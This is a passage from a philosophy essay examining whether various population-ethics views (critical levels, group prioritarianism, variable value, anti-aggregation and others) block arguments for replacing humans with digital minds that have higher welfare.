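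Because the critical level is subtracted once per life, the total also depends on where one life ends and another begins, which is often unclear for software. Suppose the critical level is 5 and an operator runs a digital mind a thousand times, with welfare 3 in each run. The runs count as a loss of 2,000 if each is a separate life, but as a gain of 2,995 if they are episodes in one long life.

### Why the level helps the more intense mind

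In the standard example, with a critical level of 5, a human at welfare 10 contributes 5 and a digital mind at welfare 1,000 contributes 995. Subtracting the critical level halves the human's contribution but reduces the digital mind's by only half a per cent. The digital mind therefore contributes 199 times as much as the human, compared with 100 times on the total view. If the critical level is 9, it contributes 991 times as much.

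When one digital mind replaces one human, the level makes no difference to how much better the world becomes:

(1,000 − c) − (10 − c) = 990

Thornley (2022) gives the general proof in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. Critical-level views subtract the same amount for each life, so when two populations are the same size, the subtractions cancel and only the sums of welfare matter. Some versions give less weight to welfare at higher levels, but they still rank one digital mind with greater welfare above one human, as long as extra welfare always counts for something. Shiller's proposal could take this form, with one artificial child replacing each human child.

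The critical level c does matter when ten digital minds replace one human, because the swap adds nine lives. The improvement is 9,990 − 9c, so the swap makes the world worse only if c is above 1,110. But a human at 10 would then count as a loss of more than 1,100, and each digital mind as a loss of more than 110. The best world would be an empty one, unless someone could build minds that were better off still, so a level high enough to rule out the swap wouldn't support keeping humanity either.

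Killing people to make room is a slightly different case. Suppose the critical level is 5, and someone who would have had a lifetime welfare of 10 is killed halfway through, after enjoying 5. The view still subtracts 5 for their life, because they have lived, and it subtracts another 5 for the newcomer's life. The newcomer therefore makes up for the death only if their life is worth at least 10, whereas on the total view 5 would be enough. This gives living people some protection against newcomers who would be no better off than they are, but almost none against a mind with a lifetime welfare of 1,000.

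### The Sadistic Conclusion

A positive critical level has a well-known problem. With a level of 5, adding one person in agony at welfare −100 counts as a loss of 105, while adding a hundred people at welfare 3 counts as a loss of 200. This implies that it would be better to create the tormented person than the hundred people who are modestly glad to be alive, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion. The same conclusion would apply to a software company choosing between creating one tortured mind and a hundred simple, contented ones.

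Some philosophers avoid it by setting the critical level back to zero and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. O'Brien cites Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö as defenders of this position, and Zuber and colleagues stated in 2021 that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be acceptable. But a critical level of zero gives the total view, so philosophers who accept it have no answer to the case of the thousand digital minds at welfare 3.

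Another reply is that lives between 0 and 5 are not good for the people who live them. If 5 is the true neutral point, nobody with a good life counts as a loss. But this is the total view with its zero moved to 5, so enough lives just above 5 would outweigh any number of wonderful ones. That may sound less repugnant if a life at 5 is fairly comfortable. Thornley replies that wherever the line falls, some life just above it will differ from a life just below it by only a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. It is hard to believe that so small a difference could make enough lives of the first kind better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the second kind worse than any population of awful ones.

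Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *The axiomatic approach to population ethics*, describe "restricted" critical-level principles, some of which avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and always rank lives worth living above lives not worth living. But these principles violate an independence condition. Such conditions require that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on people who are equally well off in both. Without such a condition, whether to create a digital mind could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

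None of these repairs is meant to solve the problem of intensity. Defenders of a critical-level view with no sadistic implications would still have to explain why one mind at 1,000 is not better than one human at 10.

### A range of critical levels

Many people find it implausible that there is one exact level at which a life starts to improve the world. Critical-range views replace that single level with a range, say from 0 to 4. One population is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much value whichever level in the range is used as the critical level. If it has more value at some levels and less at others, the two populations are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in Thornley's term.

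Thornley's example compares one person at welfare 5 with three people, each at welfare 2. If the critical level is 0, the three are better, by 6 to 5. If it is 4, the one is better, by 1 to −6. If the critical range includes both levels, the two populations are incommensurable.

Broome defends a view of this kind, on which it is indeterminate whether adding a life within the range is an improvement. Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold instead that the outcomes with and without that life are "on a par", meaning comparable but not exactly equal. If the range begins at the neutral level, these views avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a mildly good life no longer makes the world worse.

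These views still favour a one-for-one replacement, since the digital mind is 990 better at every level in the range. This is a general feature of such views. *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) examines a whole class of incomplete rankings, all of which still rank populations of the same size. The ten-for-one swap becomes unrankable only if the range extends past 1,110.

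A range of more ordinary width puts humans in a worse position than no range at all. If the range runs from 0 to 20, adding a human at welfare 10 makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a digital mind at 1,000 makes it better. People would then have a reason to create digital minds but no such reason to have human children.

A range wide enough to include both kinds of life removes that imbalance but has another fault. Broome complains that neutrality on these views is "greedy", meaning that adding neutral lives can cancel out real harm. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1,200, and someone creates a digital mind at 1,000 by reducing a living human's welfare from 10 to −100. The change is an improvement at a critical level of 0 and a loss at 1,200, so the two outcomes are incommensurable. The range therefore prevents the ten-for-one swap from being an improvement, but it also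 implies that torturing a human doesn't make things worse if doing so creates a happy digital mind. Rabinowicz, Frick and Johan Gustafsson accept greedy neutrality as a consequence of their views, while Broome and Thornley find it troubling.

In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show that, under some plausible conditions, the critical levels must form an unbroken interval. So a defender of humanity also could not choose a few convenient levels and leave out the ones between them.

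Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, propose a different source of incomparability. They use a single critical level but count one population as better than another only if its value is higher by a certain margin, which depends on the difference in size. With a critical level of 5, the ten-for-one swap gains 9,945 in value and adds nine lives, so a margin of 10,000 for a difference of nine would leave it unranked. An advantage of this view is that human lives still count as good. But designers could overcome the margin by making each of the ten minds 6 units better off. Blocking one-for-one replacement would require a margin of more than 990 between populations of the same size. In that case, giving a single human an extra 900 units of welfare would not count as an improvement either.

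Thornley's own proposal, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, can leave even populations of the same size unranked. He observes that there is often no precise answer to how much of one good is worth a given amount of some bad. A turbulent life with great joys and deep miseries may be neither better nor worse than a quiet, dull one, and a small improvement to the dull life, such as ketchup on the potatoes, does not change this. For the same reason, there might be no ranking between a human life and a blissful digital life that contains more suffering. This is a more promising way to resist one-for-one replacement than any critical level. But it works only if the digital life is worse in some respect, and designers would try to make it better in every respect.

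### Separate levels for humans and digital minds

A single critical level does not block replacing humans one-for-one with digital minds, because it applies equally to both. The obvious remedy is to set a higher level for digital minds than for humans.

Economists have considered separate critical levels for animals. Blackorby and Donaldson applied critical-level utilitarianism to livestock farming in 1992. Carlier and Treich explain in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* (2020) that this model gives equal weight to human and animal welfare, and that it uses critical levels because people's choices about meat determine how many animals will exist. They object that few people would give a rat or an insect the same moral weight as a human.

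A view can give equal weight to the welfare of different kinds of beings and still set different critical levels for them. A weight changes how much every gain and loss matters throughout a life, whereas a critical level affects only whether it is good that the life exists. Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, report that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997, 2005) set a higher level for humans than for other animals. Their reason was that humans, unlike mice and fish, can lead integrated lives, in which they care about their own past and future. If greater capacities call for a higher level, digital minds with greater capacities than ours should have a higher level than we do.

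The levels would have to be very far apart. Let c_H be the human level and c_D the digital level. Replacing one human with one digital mind fails to improve the world only if

10 − c_H ≥ 1,000 − c_D

which means that c_D must be at least 990 higher than c_H. With a human level of 5, the digital level would have to be 995. Even that would not stop the ten-for-one swap, since ten minds would contribute 5 each and the human only 5 in all. Blocking that swap takes a digital level of 999.5, and blocking replacement by any number of minds takes 1,000. If engineers later built minds at welfare 2,000, the level would have to rise again.

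Greater capacity alone does not justify such a gap. Suppose digital minds have a hundred times the human capacity for welfare, and their critical level rises in proportion, from 5 to 500. A digital mind at 1,000 then contributes 500, still a hundred times the human's 5. The level would have to rise about twice as fast as capacity, and the only apparent reason for choosing that rate is that it gives the desired answer.

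Cato and Ishida also question whether greater capacity should raise the critical level at all. A biological difference cannot settle a moral question without a moral premise, and they suggest that the missing premise is a kind of perfectionism, on which it is valuable for beings to exercise their characteristic capacities. They test this by imagining beings like H. G. Wells's Eloi, who are human except for much weaker minds. If the Eloi have a lower critical level, then at some level of welfare it is good that an Eloi exists but not that an equally well-off human does. Cato and Ishida find this implausible, because a perfectionist should if anything prefer the more capable being. Perfectionism would therefore seem to support a lower critical level for more capable digital minds than for us.

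Kyllönen's *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* offers a different basis for separate thresholds, setting each species' threshold at what its members need to flourish. A digital mind could then fall below its own kind's threshold even if it were happier than any human. But if 1,000 is a flourishing life for a digital mind, a life at that level meets the threshold. The view would therefore favour humans only where digital minds failed to live up to their potential.

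Large gaps between critical levels also have consequences that are hard to accept. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that critical-level utilitarians face problems whether they set one level for all species or a different one for each. If the level is low for insects and high for humans, a single mayfly just above its level is better than a large human civilisation whose members have good lives just below theirs. Similarly, if the level is 5 for humans and 995 for digital minds, one human at welfare 6 would be better than a trillion digital minds at 990.

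Cato and Ishida prove that the difficulty is systematic. When the critical level for humans is lower than the one for another species, no number of barely happy members of that species can outweigh a population of very happy humans. But the view then implies that one human with a life not worth living is better than a large enough population of other beings with good lives. In the digital case, two are enough, because a human in agony with a welfare of −100 counts as a loss of 105, while two digital minds with a welfare of 900 each, ninety times that of an ordinary human, together count as a loss of 190. Cato and Ishida are inclined to accept this result as the lesser evil when comparing humans with insects. It is much harder to accept for minds that are happier and more capable than humans.

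Separate critical levels also require giving up impartiality between species. If it makes no moral difference which kind of being has a given amount of welfare, adding a human with a welfare of 500 must be exactly as good as adding a digital mind with a welfare of 500, so both must have the same critical level. Someone who sets the levels 990 apart assumes that it matters whether a being is human, and needs an argument for that.

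Even with such an argument, separate levels would protect humans only until the digital minds existed. If taking the resources of a human with welfare 10 would raise an existing digital mind's welfare from 100 to 1,000, the levels would cancel out because both beings exist either way, and the transfer would make the outcome at least 890 better.

Cato and Ishida consider one view that would protect humans even then. It ranks populations by first applying critical-level utilitarianism to their human members, and other species count only to break ties. On this view, no amount of digital happiness could make up for the loss of one human whose life is above the critical level for humans. It would also be better to let a trillion existing digital minds suffer than to give one human a headache. Cato and Ishida admit that this priority for humans looks speciesist. They suggest that giving humans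 priority over simple creatures such as insects might be justifiable, but that giving them priority over whales may already be morally problematic.

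## Does it help if extra welfare counts for less and less?

A critical level subtracts the same amount from every life, so it doesn't change the gap between a human at welfare 10 and a digital mind at 1,000. A view could instead narrow the gap by letting extra welfare count for less and less. Ordinary prioritarianism does this within each life and still favours ten digital minds over one human. But the discount could be steeper, or apply to the welfare of a whole population or group.

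### A ceiling on what one life can add

If no life can add more than 10 to the value of the world, one digital mind at that ceiling adds only as much as a human at 10, though ten such digital minds still add more than the human. The one digital mind and the human are equal only because the human is also at the ceiling. If the ceiling is set at the value of the best possible human life, say 20, an ordinary human at 10 counts for half as much as a single digital mind.

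A ceiling protects humans in a case where person-affecting views do not. If a digital mind already exists at welfare 100, taking a human's resources to raise it to 1,000 adds no value, because the mind is past the ceiling. But the ceiling does not protect a human whose resources could raise several digital minds from 1 to 10.

A ceiling on lifetime welfare also has a strange implication. Once a happy sixty-year-old has reached it, replacing them with a baby would be an improvement, because they add nothing by living longer while the baby starts from zero. Applying the ceiling to each moment avoids this, but a digital mind that runs a hundred times as fast as a human one can have a hundred times as many moments, so its total welfare could still be far greater.

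It is also unclear why there should be a limit on how much a mind's happiness counts but not on how much its suffering counts. If each mind can count for no more than 10 and no less than −10, a mind in torment at −1,000 would count as only slightly bad, and one contented mind at 10 would make up for it. If there is no lower limit, the tormented mind outweighs 99 blissful ones, which count for only 990 in total, so a digital population in which one mind in a hundred suffered that much would be worse than no population at all.

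Suppose each unit of welfare counts for less than the one below it, at every level. If moral value is plotted against welfare, the curve can then flatten out at the top but not at the bottom. Someone who accepts the discount throughout therefore doesn't need a separate rule about suffering, but must accept that misery matters far more than bliss. That is a strong reason to be cautious about creating digital minds at all.

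### Counting lives for less in a large population

In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) defends principles on which additional people have more value when the population is small than when it is large. These "variable value" views resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones, as the survey *Population Ethics* explains.

A simple formula shows how such a view treats digital minds. It multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with population size *n* but never reaches 100:

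value = average welfare × 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Who lives | Total view | Variable value formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 humans at 10 | 1,000 | 634 |
| 1,000 digital minds at 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99,996 |
| The same digital minds and 100 humans at 10 | 1,001,000 | 90,999 |

The formula cuts the digital minds' advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 158, because their greater numbers now matter little, though their welfare per head still counts in full. The result in the last row is worse for humans than any result on the total view. Once there are enough happy digital minds, adding happy humans lowers average welfare and so makes the world worse, even if supporting them takes no resources.

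The discount for numbers may also be very small in practice. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) fit two leading variable value views to plausible figures for everyone who ever lives, and assume that adding people with good lives is an improvement in at least a few cases. Under these conditions, both views are almost identical to the total view.

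A variable value view would treat humans better if it counted them separately from digital minds. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, notes that Hurka introduces his view with Thomas Aquinas's remark that although an angel may be better than a stone, it does not follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. If each additional digital mind matters less because so many already exist, the first humans counted may matter more than another trillion digital minds. But this requires a reason to treat humans and digital minds as different groups.

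### Group Prioritarianism

Hong wants a reply to the argument for succession that is available to people who care only about consequences and judge them only by welfare. He thinks it would be a shame if "Team Humanity" excluded them, and dangerous if they concluded that humans must be replaced.

Hong's theory, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups as ordinary prioritarianism does to worse-off individuals. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare a year each, while a shopping mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans one extra unit each. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would think it worse to wipe out the bears. Similarly, many people favour reparations to a group that suffered in the past, even if its members are now as well off as everyone else. Hong explains these judgments by saying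 that the welfare of groups matters, though one could instead say that biodiversity or justice matters in itself.

Let W_h be the total welfare of humans and W_d the total welfare of digital minds. The value of the world is

value = g(W_h) + g(W_d)

where *g* is a concave function, one that rises more slowly as welfare increases. If digital minds as a group already have enormous welfare, giving them more adds little.

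How much humans should get depends on *g*. Suppose humans receive x% of all resources and digital minds receive the other y%, and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient at turning resources into welfare. Human welfare is then x and digital welfare 1,000y. If *g* is the square root, the best division maximises

√x + √(1,000y), where x + y = 100

At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference, so an extra unit of resources must add the same value in either group:

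1 / (2√x) = √1,000 / (2√y)

This gives y = 1,000x, so humans should get 1/1,001 of resources, or about 0.1%. If digital minds are *k* times as efficient, the human share is 1/(1 + *k*).

If *g* is instead the natural logarithm, the best division gives each group 50% of the resources, whatever the value of *k*. This is because ln(1,000y) equals ln y + ln 1,000, and the second term is the same however the resources are divided. The best division therefore maximises ln x + ln y, which happens when x and y are equal.

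A still more concave function, such as g(W) = −1/W, would give humans most of the resources, because digital minds need so little to do well. Hong does not discuss this function, but it shows that the division of resources depends heavily on which function is chosen.

| Efficiency of digital minds compared with humans | Human share, square root | Human share, logarithm | Human share, −1/W |
|---|---|---|---|
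| 10 times | 9.1% | 50% | 76% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 50% | 97% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% | 50% | 99.9% |

The theory does not determine which function is right. Hong uses the square root because it is simple, and notes that at an efficiency of 10,000 it matches the 0.01% share for humans that Shulman and Bostrom suggested as a compromise.

With the square root, replacing the last human makes things worse only if there are resources for more than about 250 humans. In the series of swaps that starts with 100 humans, every swap is an improvement. Even the last one raises the value from about 998, for one human and 990 digital minds, to 1,000, for 1,000 digital minds. With resources for eight billion humans, the best outcome would include about eight million humans if digital minds were 1,000 times as efficient, and about 8,000 if they were a million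 times as efficient. A population of 8,000 is below some of the estimates that Torres cites for the smallest population that could avoid dying out.

### Why creating a new group cannot be an improvement

The theory so far gives people a strong reason to create digital minds. If humans have all the resources, the square-root formula gives the world a value of 10. Moving 1% of the resources to a new group of digital minds would raise that value to 41.6. On the logarithmic version, a group with no welfare contributes minus infinity, so the absence of digital minds would be infinitely bad.

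Hong gives another example. Suppose a society with total welfare of 1,000 begins to oppress bald people slightly, making them a separate group. Bald people now have 499 units of welfare and everyone else has 500. If the value of a society is the sum of the square roots of each group's welfare, it rises from 31.6 to 44.7, although nobody has gained and some people have lost. Any theory that gives more value to welfare spread across groups will have this result if it also counts groups that people create.

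Hong therefore adds the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations containing different groups are incomparable. It resembles Narveson's view about individuals, in that it gives people reason to make existing groups happy but no reason to create happy groups. On this principle, a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one that humans share with digital minds, so the welfare digital minds would have is no reason to create them.

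Once both groups exist, the principle allows comparisons again. Hong argues that humans will have existed even if they later die out, so a future in which digital minds replace them contains the same two groups as a shared future. The replacement future can therefore be worse than the shared one, and on his theory it is. This result is stronger than that of strong person-affecting views, which imply only that neither population is better.

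But on this principle, replacement is wrong only if humans and digital minds could share the world. If people had to choose between remaining alone and handing it over to digital successors, the two options would be incomparable.

Under this principle, oppressing the bald no longer makes the world better, but it doesn't make it worse either, because the society now contains different groups. Hong admits that this is unsavoury. Under a weaker principle, the effect on groups would be one consideration among several, and the oppression could count as bad because it reduces total welfare. But the same concern for total welfare might then justify replacing humanity. Hong chooses the strong version "in the interests of humanity", a reason that will not persuade anyone who is undecided about replacement.

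### Which groups count?

The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and the total view, or whichever other view one uses to measure a group's welfare, if everyone belongs to one group. Both prioritarianism and the total view favour replacing humanity, so Hong needs humans and digital minds to be two groups.

He suggests that a grouping matters if it helps explain a vast difference in welfare. Race and gender can qualify, as can the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries, but the number of hairs on someone's head does not. He adds that groups with similar welfare can also count, as when a country provides schools for a linguistic minority. Humans might therefore deserve special provision even among digital minds no happier than humans.

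A critic could propose a group made up of everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare. Hong replies that nobody thinks Bob deserves more because he belongs to that group. In his view, we discover which groups matter partly by asking which transfers between groups would be improvements. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it can't settle this dispute, because people who favour succession deny that a transfer is an improvement merely because the recipients are human.

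The number of groups matters too. Suppose that digital minds come in 99 kinds that differ enough to count separately, each 1,000 times as efficient as humans. Once they all exist, the logarithmic version gives humans 1% of resources instead of 50%, and the square-root version gives them about 0.001%. Hong considers a related case in which each human's replacements form a new group, and answers that people could not treat every new mind as socially distinct. But his own test for separate groups is a vast difference in welfare, and engineers could easily build minds that differ that much. Dividing humanity into several groups would instead increase its combined share.

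### Ancient history and neglected masses

Because reparations are meant to make up for past losses, Group Prioritarianism has to count the welfare of the dead. Whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or an equally well-off non-Egyptian could then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Hong considers this a strength, because he thinks history should affect what groups owe one another. The theory also never implies that additional happy people make the world worse, as the average view can.

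Counting the past is risky for humans, though, because they have a long history and digital minds have none. Suppose all past human lives together contained a thousandth of the welfare that humans could get from the world's remaining resources. At an efficiency of 1,000, the square-root version would then give all those resources to digital minds, while the logarithm would still give humans almost half. Past welfare might be negligible compared with what many galaxies could provide, but not compared with what the Earth can provide over the next few centuries.

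Another objection is that the theory can justify neglecting huge numbers of badly-off individuals. Hong imagines a few extremely happy royals, the Few, and a vast population with lives barely worth living, the Masses. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more member of the Few, whose life would be just okay. If *g* is concave enough, creating the extra royal is better on this theory, because the Masses are so numerous that their total welfare is already high.

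The two functions Hong uses, the square root and the logarithm, do not have this result. Suppose the Masses are a trillion people at 0.01, the Few are ten people at 100, and a new royal at 10 could be added to the Few. Under both functions, doubling the welfare of the Masses counts for more than adding the royal, whereas under −1/W adding the royal counts for about 200,000 times as much as the doubling. The logarithm does fail a milder test, because it ranks adding the royal above a half-per-cent improvement for all of the Masses, which is worth 50 million units. A more concave function leaves humans a larger share but leads to more neglect of the poor members of large groups.

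Hong's first reply is to measure each group's welfare with a variable value view, so that a group no longer counts as well off just because it contains a huge number of poor lives. His second is to accept the result. Humans are the Few compared with insects and the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries. He presents Group Prioritarianism as a middle way between a theory that always favours large, badly-off groups, which would give everything to insects, and one that always favours the groups with the best lives, which would give everything to digital minds.

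### The argument from diversity

Humans might also be worth keeping because a world of near-identical digital minds would lack variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) points out that almost every standard theory implies that we should create such a world. With limited resources, we would produce the most welfare by finding the most efficient kind of life and copying it as often as possible.

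The philosopher William MacAskill, who developed the Saturation View with Christian Tarsney, finds this future impoverished. Few people would choose to spend a very long life repeating their single best moment, even if they never got bored, and he thinks variety may matter between lives as it does within one. On the Saturation View, similar experiences contribute to the same region of a space of possible experiences, and there is a limit to how much value each region can add. In a simplified model with nine kinds of experience, a world that repeats one kind has a value below 6, however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9.

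Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one can make some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this in his replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, but notes that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also accept that a world can be better without being better for anyone.

The view is a poor defence of humanity, for three reasons:

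- Copies lose value slowly. MacAskill thinks a second identical mind adds almost as much as the first, and Forethought suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to the limit for one kind. For a choice about eight billion humans, the view would be very close to the total view.
- What counts is the kind of experience and not who has it. A digital mind that lived through a human childhood or a human love affair could fill the same region.
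- Digital minds could have experiences that humans cannot. MacAskill says that even a joyful and diverse future would achieve only a small fraction of its possible value if all its forms of life were human in origin.

The view therefore gives people a reason to create digital minds, which a person-affecting view does not. Suffering also poses a problem for it. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, adding a trillion tortured minds to a world that already contains enough similar torture makes it barely worse. If only the value of happiness levels off, a minuscule chance of vast suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia. Forethought calls the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

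Shiller agrees that something valuable would be lost if identical artificial creatures took over the Earth. But he expects artificial minds to be more varied than humans, who have similar bodies, psychology and interests. Humans have also destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, and an efficient artificial society could return much of the planet to nature. And he doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives just to add variety, though that objection does not apply to people who are already alive.

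Shiller would allow small human communities for the sake of diversity, but he argues, citing Hurka, that a token population would be enough. This follows naturally from any view on which additional members of a kind count for less and less. The first few thousand humans may be extremely valuable, but the same discount applies to the rest of humanity.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, also discounts duplicates, but starts from what an agent has reason to care about. Each agent has a pattern made up of such things as memories, values and relationships, and parts of that pattern exist in others. A spouse carries much of it and a stranger very little. The agent should weigh everyone's welfare *w* by their connectedness *c*, the fraction of the pattern for which they get credit:

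value = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Minds that carry the same piece of information share the credit for it equally. A thousand identical copies of a mind therefore count for no more than one, and Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of them to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. The same rule disturbingly implies that copying a mind in agony a thousand times would make things no worse.

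Hendrycks applies the formula to communities as well as individuals. Public officials should judge policies by how well the carriers of their community's pattern are doing, so they should not close a city's parks to power a blissful machine with no connection to the city. He also argues that dividing credit prevents replacement. Suppose *N* existing people share a fraction *s* of their community's pattern with *M* newcomers. If adding the newcomers leaves everyone's welfare the same, the community's value changes by

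M/(N + M) × s × (newcomers' welfare − existing people's welfare)

The first term never exceeds 1, so the value newcomers can add is limited, however many there are. If they are worse off than the existing people, the change in value is negative. The derivation is correct, and it answers the version of the argument for succession that relies on trillions of barely happy minds.

But the sign reverses when the newcomers are better off. Take 100 humans at welfare 10 and 1,000 digital minds at welfare 1,000 that carry 5% of the human community's pattern, perhaps because they learned from human writing. The humans alone have a value of 10, since their connectedness adds up to 1. Adding the digital minds raises the value to 55. If the digital minds replace the humans, 95% of the pattern disappears, but the value is 5% of 1,000, or 50. Replacement is therefore worse than sharing the world, but five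 times as good as having the humans alone. In the standard example, replacement is better than a purely human world whenever the newcomers carry more than 1% of the pattern.

An appendix to *Eigenism* proposes a version that gives extra welfare less weight. If everyone's welfare w counts as ln(w + 1), the human's 10 becomes 2.4 and the digital mind's 1,000 becomes 6.9, so successors would have to carry more than 35% of the pattern. Hendrycks also suggests using a logarithm for individuals who are irreplaceable and a straight line for those who are easy to replace. He intends this to protect the irreplaceable, but it gives them less protection when lives are happy. An irreplaceable human at 10 would count for 2.4, while an easily replaced digital mind at 1,000 would count for the full 1,000, which lowers the threshold to about 0.24%.

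Hendrycks argues that a logarithm can act like an absolute right to life, because ln w falls towards minus infinity as welfare, w, approaches zero, the level he assigns to death. This is true of his initial formula, but his final one uses ln(w + 1) so that it can also handle negative welfare. Because ln(w + 1) is zero when welfare is zero, a human's death is then a finite loss that enough digital happiness can outweigh.

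## Do views that refuse to add up claims protect humans?

Even if extra welfare counts for less, enough digital happiness can outweigh a human life as long as we add welfare up. Some philosophers object to adding it up. They think what we owe to others depends on the claims of individuals. A claim is an individual's moral call for help, and it is stronger the more they stand to gain or lose.

### The case against adding up

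In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon imagines that heavy equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Most people think the rescuers should free him at once, even if a billion people are watching. But if every viewer's disappointment counts for something and disappointments add up, some number of viewers must outweigh his pain.

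Scanlon's alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the rescuers compare Jones's claim with each viewer's claim separately. No viewer has nearly as much at stake as Jones, so his claim is the stronger one in every comparison, however many viewers there are.

This approach draws on the separateness of persons, an idea John Rawls used against utilitarianism. A patient may accept a painful operation because the person who bears the pain will also enjoy the better health. When gains and losses fall on different people, one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, explains that a combined complaint about many small harms would have to belong to someone who experiences them all, and no one does. It also seems disrespectful to weigh trivial inconveniences against someone's life.

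John Taurek went further in his 1977 paper *Should the Numbers Count?* Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, describes his central case. Six people will die without a drug. Five of them each need a fifth of the supply, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David. If someone says that saving the five is simply better, Taurek asks for whom, since nobody gets to enjoy five survivals instead of one. He would toss a coin to decide between David and the five.

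Taurek denies that the outcome is worse when more people die. Most later critics of aggregation claim only that the larger sum does not determine what people ought to do.

Weyma Lübbe, a philosopher who also rejects aggregation, would give everyone the greatest possible equal chance of rescue, which is 50% in David's case. Moreno finds a similar idea in a German triage law. If two patients each need the last ventilator for a week and a third needs it for two weeks, the law gives the two no priority, and all three join the same queue. Under such a rule, digital minds would gain no advantage from their efficiency, because a human would have an equal chance of getting the energy no matter how many digital minds that energy could run.

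Moreno adds that people may agree in advance to save the greater number if they don't know which group they will be in, because the policy improves everyone's chances. Humans have no such reason to agree to a policy that favours more numerous digital minds, since they already know they are human.

### Limited aggregation

Few philosophers fully accept Taurek's view, because it seems wrong to toss a coin when a rescue ship can reach either one person or a million. Pairwise comparison also implies that we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from paraplegia.

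Scanlon tried to make numbers count by letting additional people break ties. If we can save either A or both B and C, A's claim balances B's, and C's claim breaks the tie in favor of saving B and C. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) repeats the common objection that C's presence would also make a difference in a weighted lottery, where it would raise B and C's chance of rescue to two-thirds.

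Frances Kamm, Scanlon and Alex Voorhoeve have defended forms of limited aggregation. On these views, we may add weaker claims together against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength to be "relevant". For example, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* adopts Voorhoeve's test for whether one person's claim is relevant to another's. The test is based on the idea that people are permitted to care somewhat more about themselves than about strangers. A woman who can either avoid paraplegia or save a stranger's life may put herself first, so her claim is relevant to the stranger's. But she may not let the stranger die to spare herself a headache, so her claim to headache relief is irrelevant. She also can't complain if a rescuer saves the stranger and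 leaves her with the headache, because she would have had to do the same.

One could instead add up the headaches but cap their total badness below the badness of a death. Steuwer objects that such caps make additional victims of serious harms count for less and less. Once *n* is large enough, the view implies that it is better to save *n* people from a severe disability and one from a headache than to save *n* + 1 people from the disability.

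Pairwise comparison and limited aggregation both defeat one version of the argument for succession. Suppose the resources that keep one human alive at welfare 10 could instead give each of a trillion digital minds an extra 0.001 units. On the total view, the digital minds' combined gain of a billion units easily outweighs the human's 10. But each digital mind's claim is 10,000 times weaker than the human's, and none of them could reasonably insist on so small a gain if it meant a human's death.

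These views protect the human less if the digital minds' lives are also at stake. If a generator can sustain either one human or ten digital minds with equally good lives, pairwise comparison gives a tie, while limited aggregation favours the ten.

### Small chances of a vast future

Heikkinen, Curran and Moreno use similar reasoning against strong longtermism. This is the view that we should usually choose whatever has the best effects on the very long-term future, because so many people could live in it.

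*Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) describes a case in which Lisa must spend a million dollars on medical care. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. Longtermists would favour the foundation, but critics of aggregation would save the life.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that moral constraints on doing what is best give way when enough is at stake. Heikkinen agrees that it is right to lie to a murderer to save ten people, but points out that each of the ten has more at stake than the murderer has in hearing the truth. It would be wrong, though, to let someone die to prevent even a vast number of broken fingernails. How the stakes are divided among individuals matters, as well as how large they are in total.

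Heikkinen compares humanity's survival to Lisa's foundation because it would provide moderate benefits to a huge number of people. He thinks that coming into existence, even if it is a benefit, is a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. That is plausible for human lives, but if existence is a benefit, a super-beneficiary such as a digital mind with welfare 1,000 would gain far more from it than a poor family gains from a cash transfer. To use Heikkinen's argument against creating such minds, one would have to deny that merely possible beings have claims, as many person-affecting views do.

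Small probabilities further weaken the claims of future people. In Curran's main example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients or fund research on AI safety. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, so on average it would save 50 lives.

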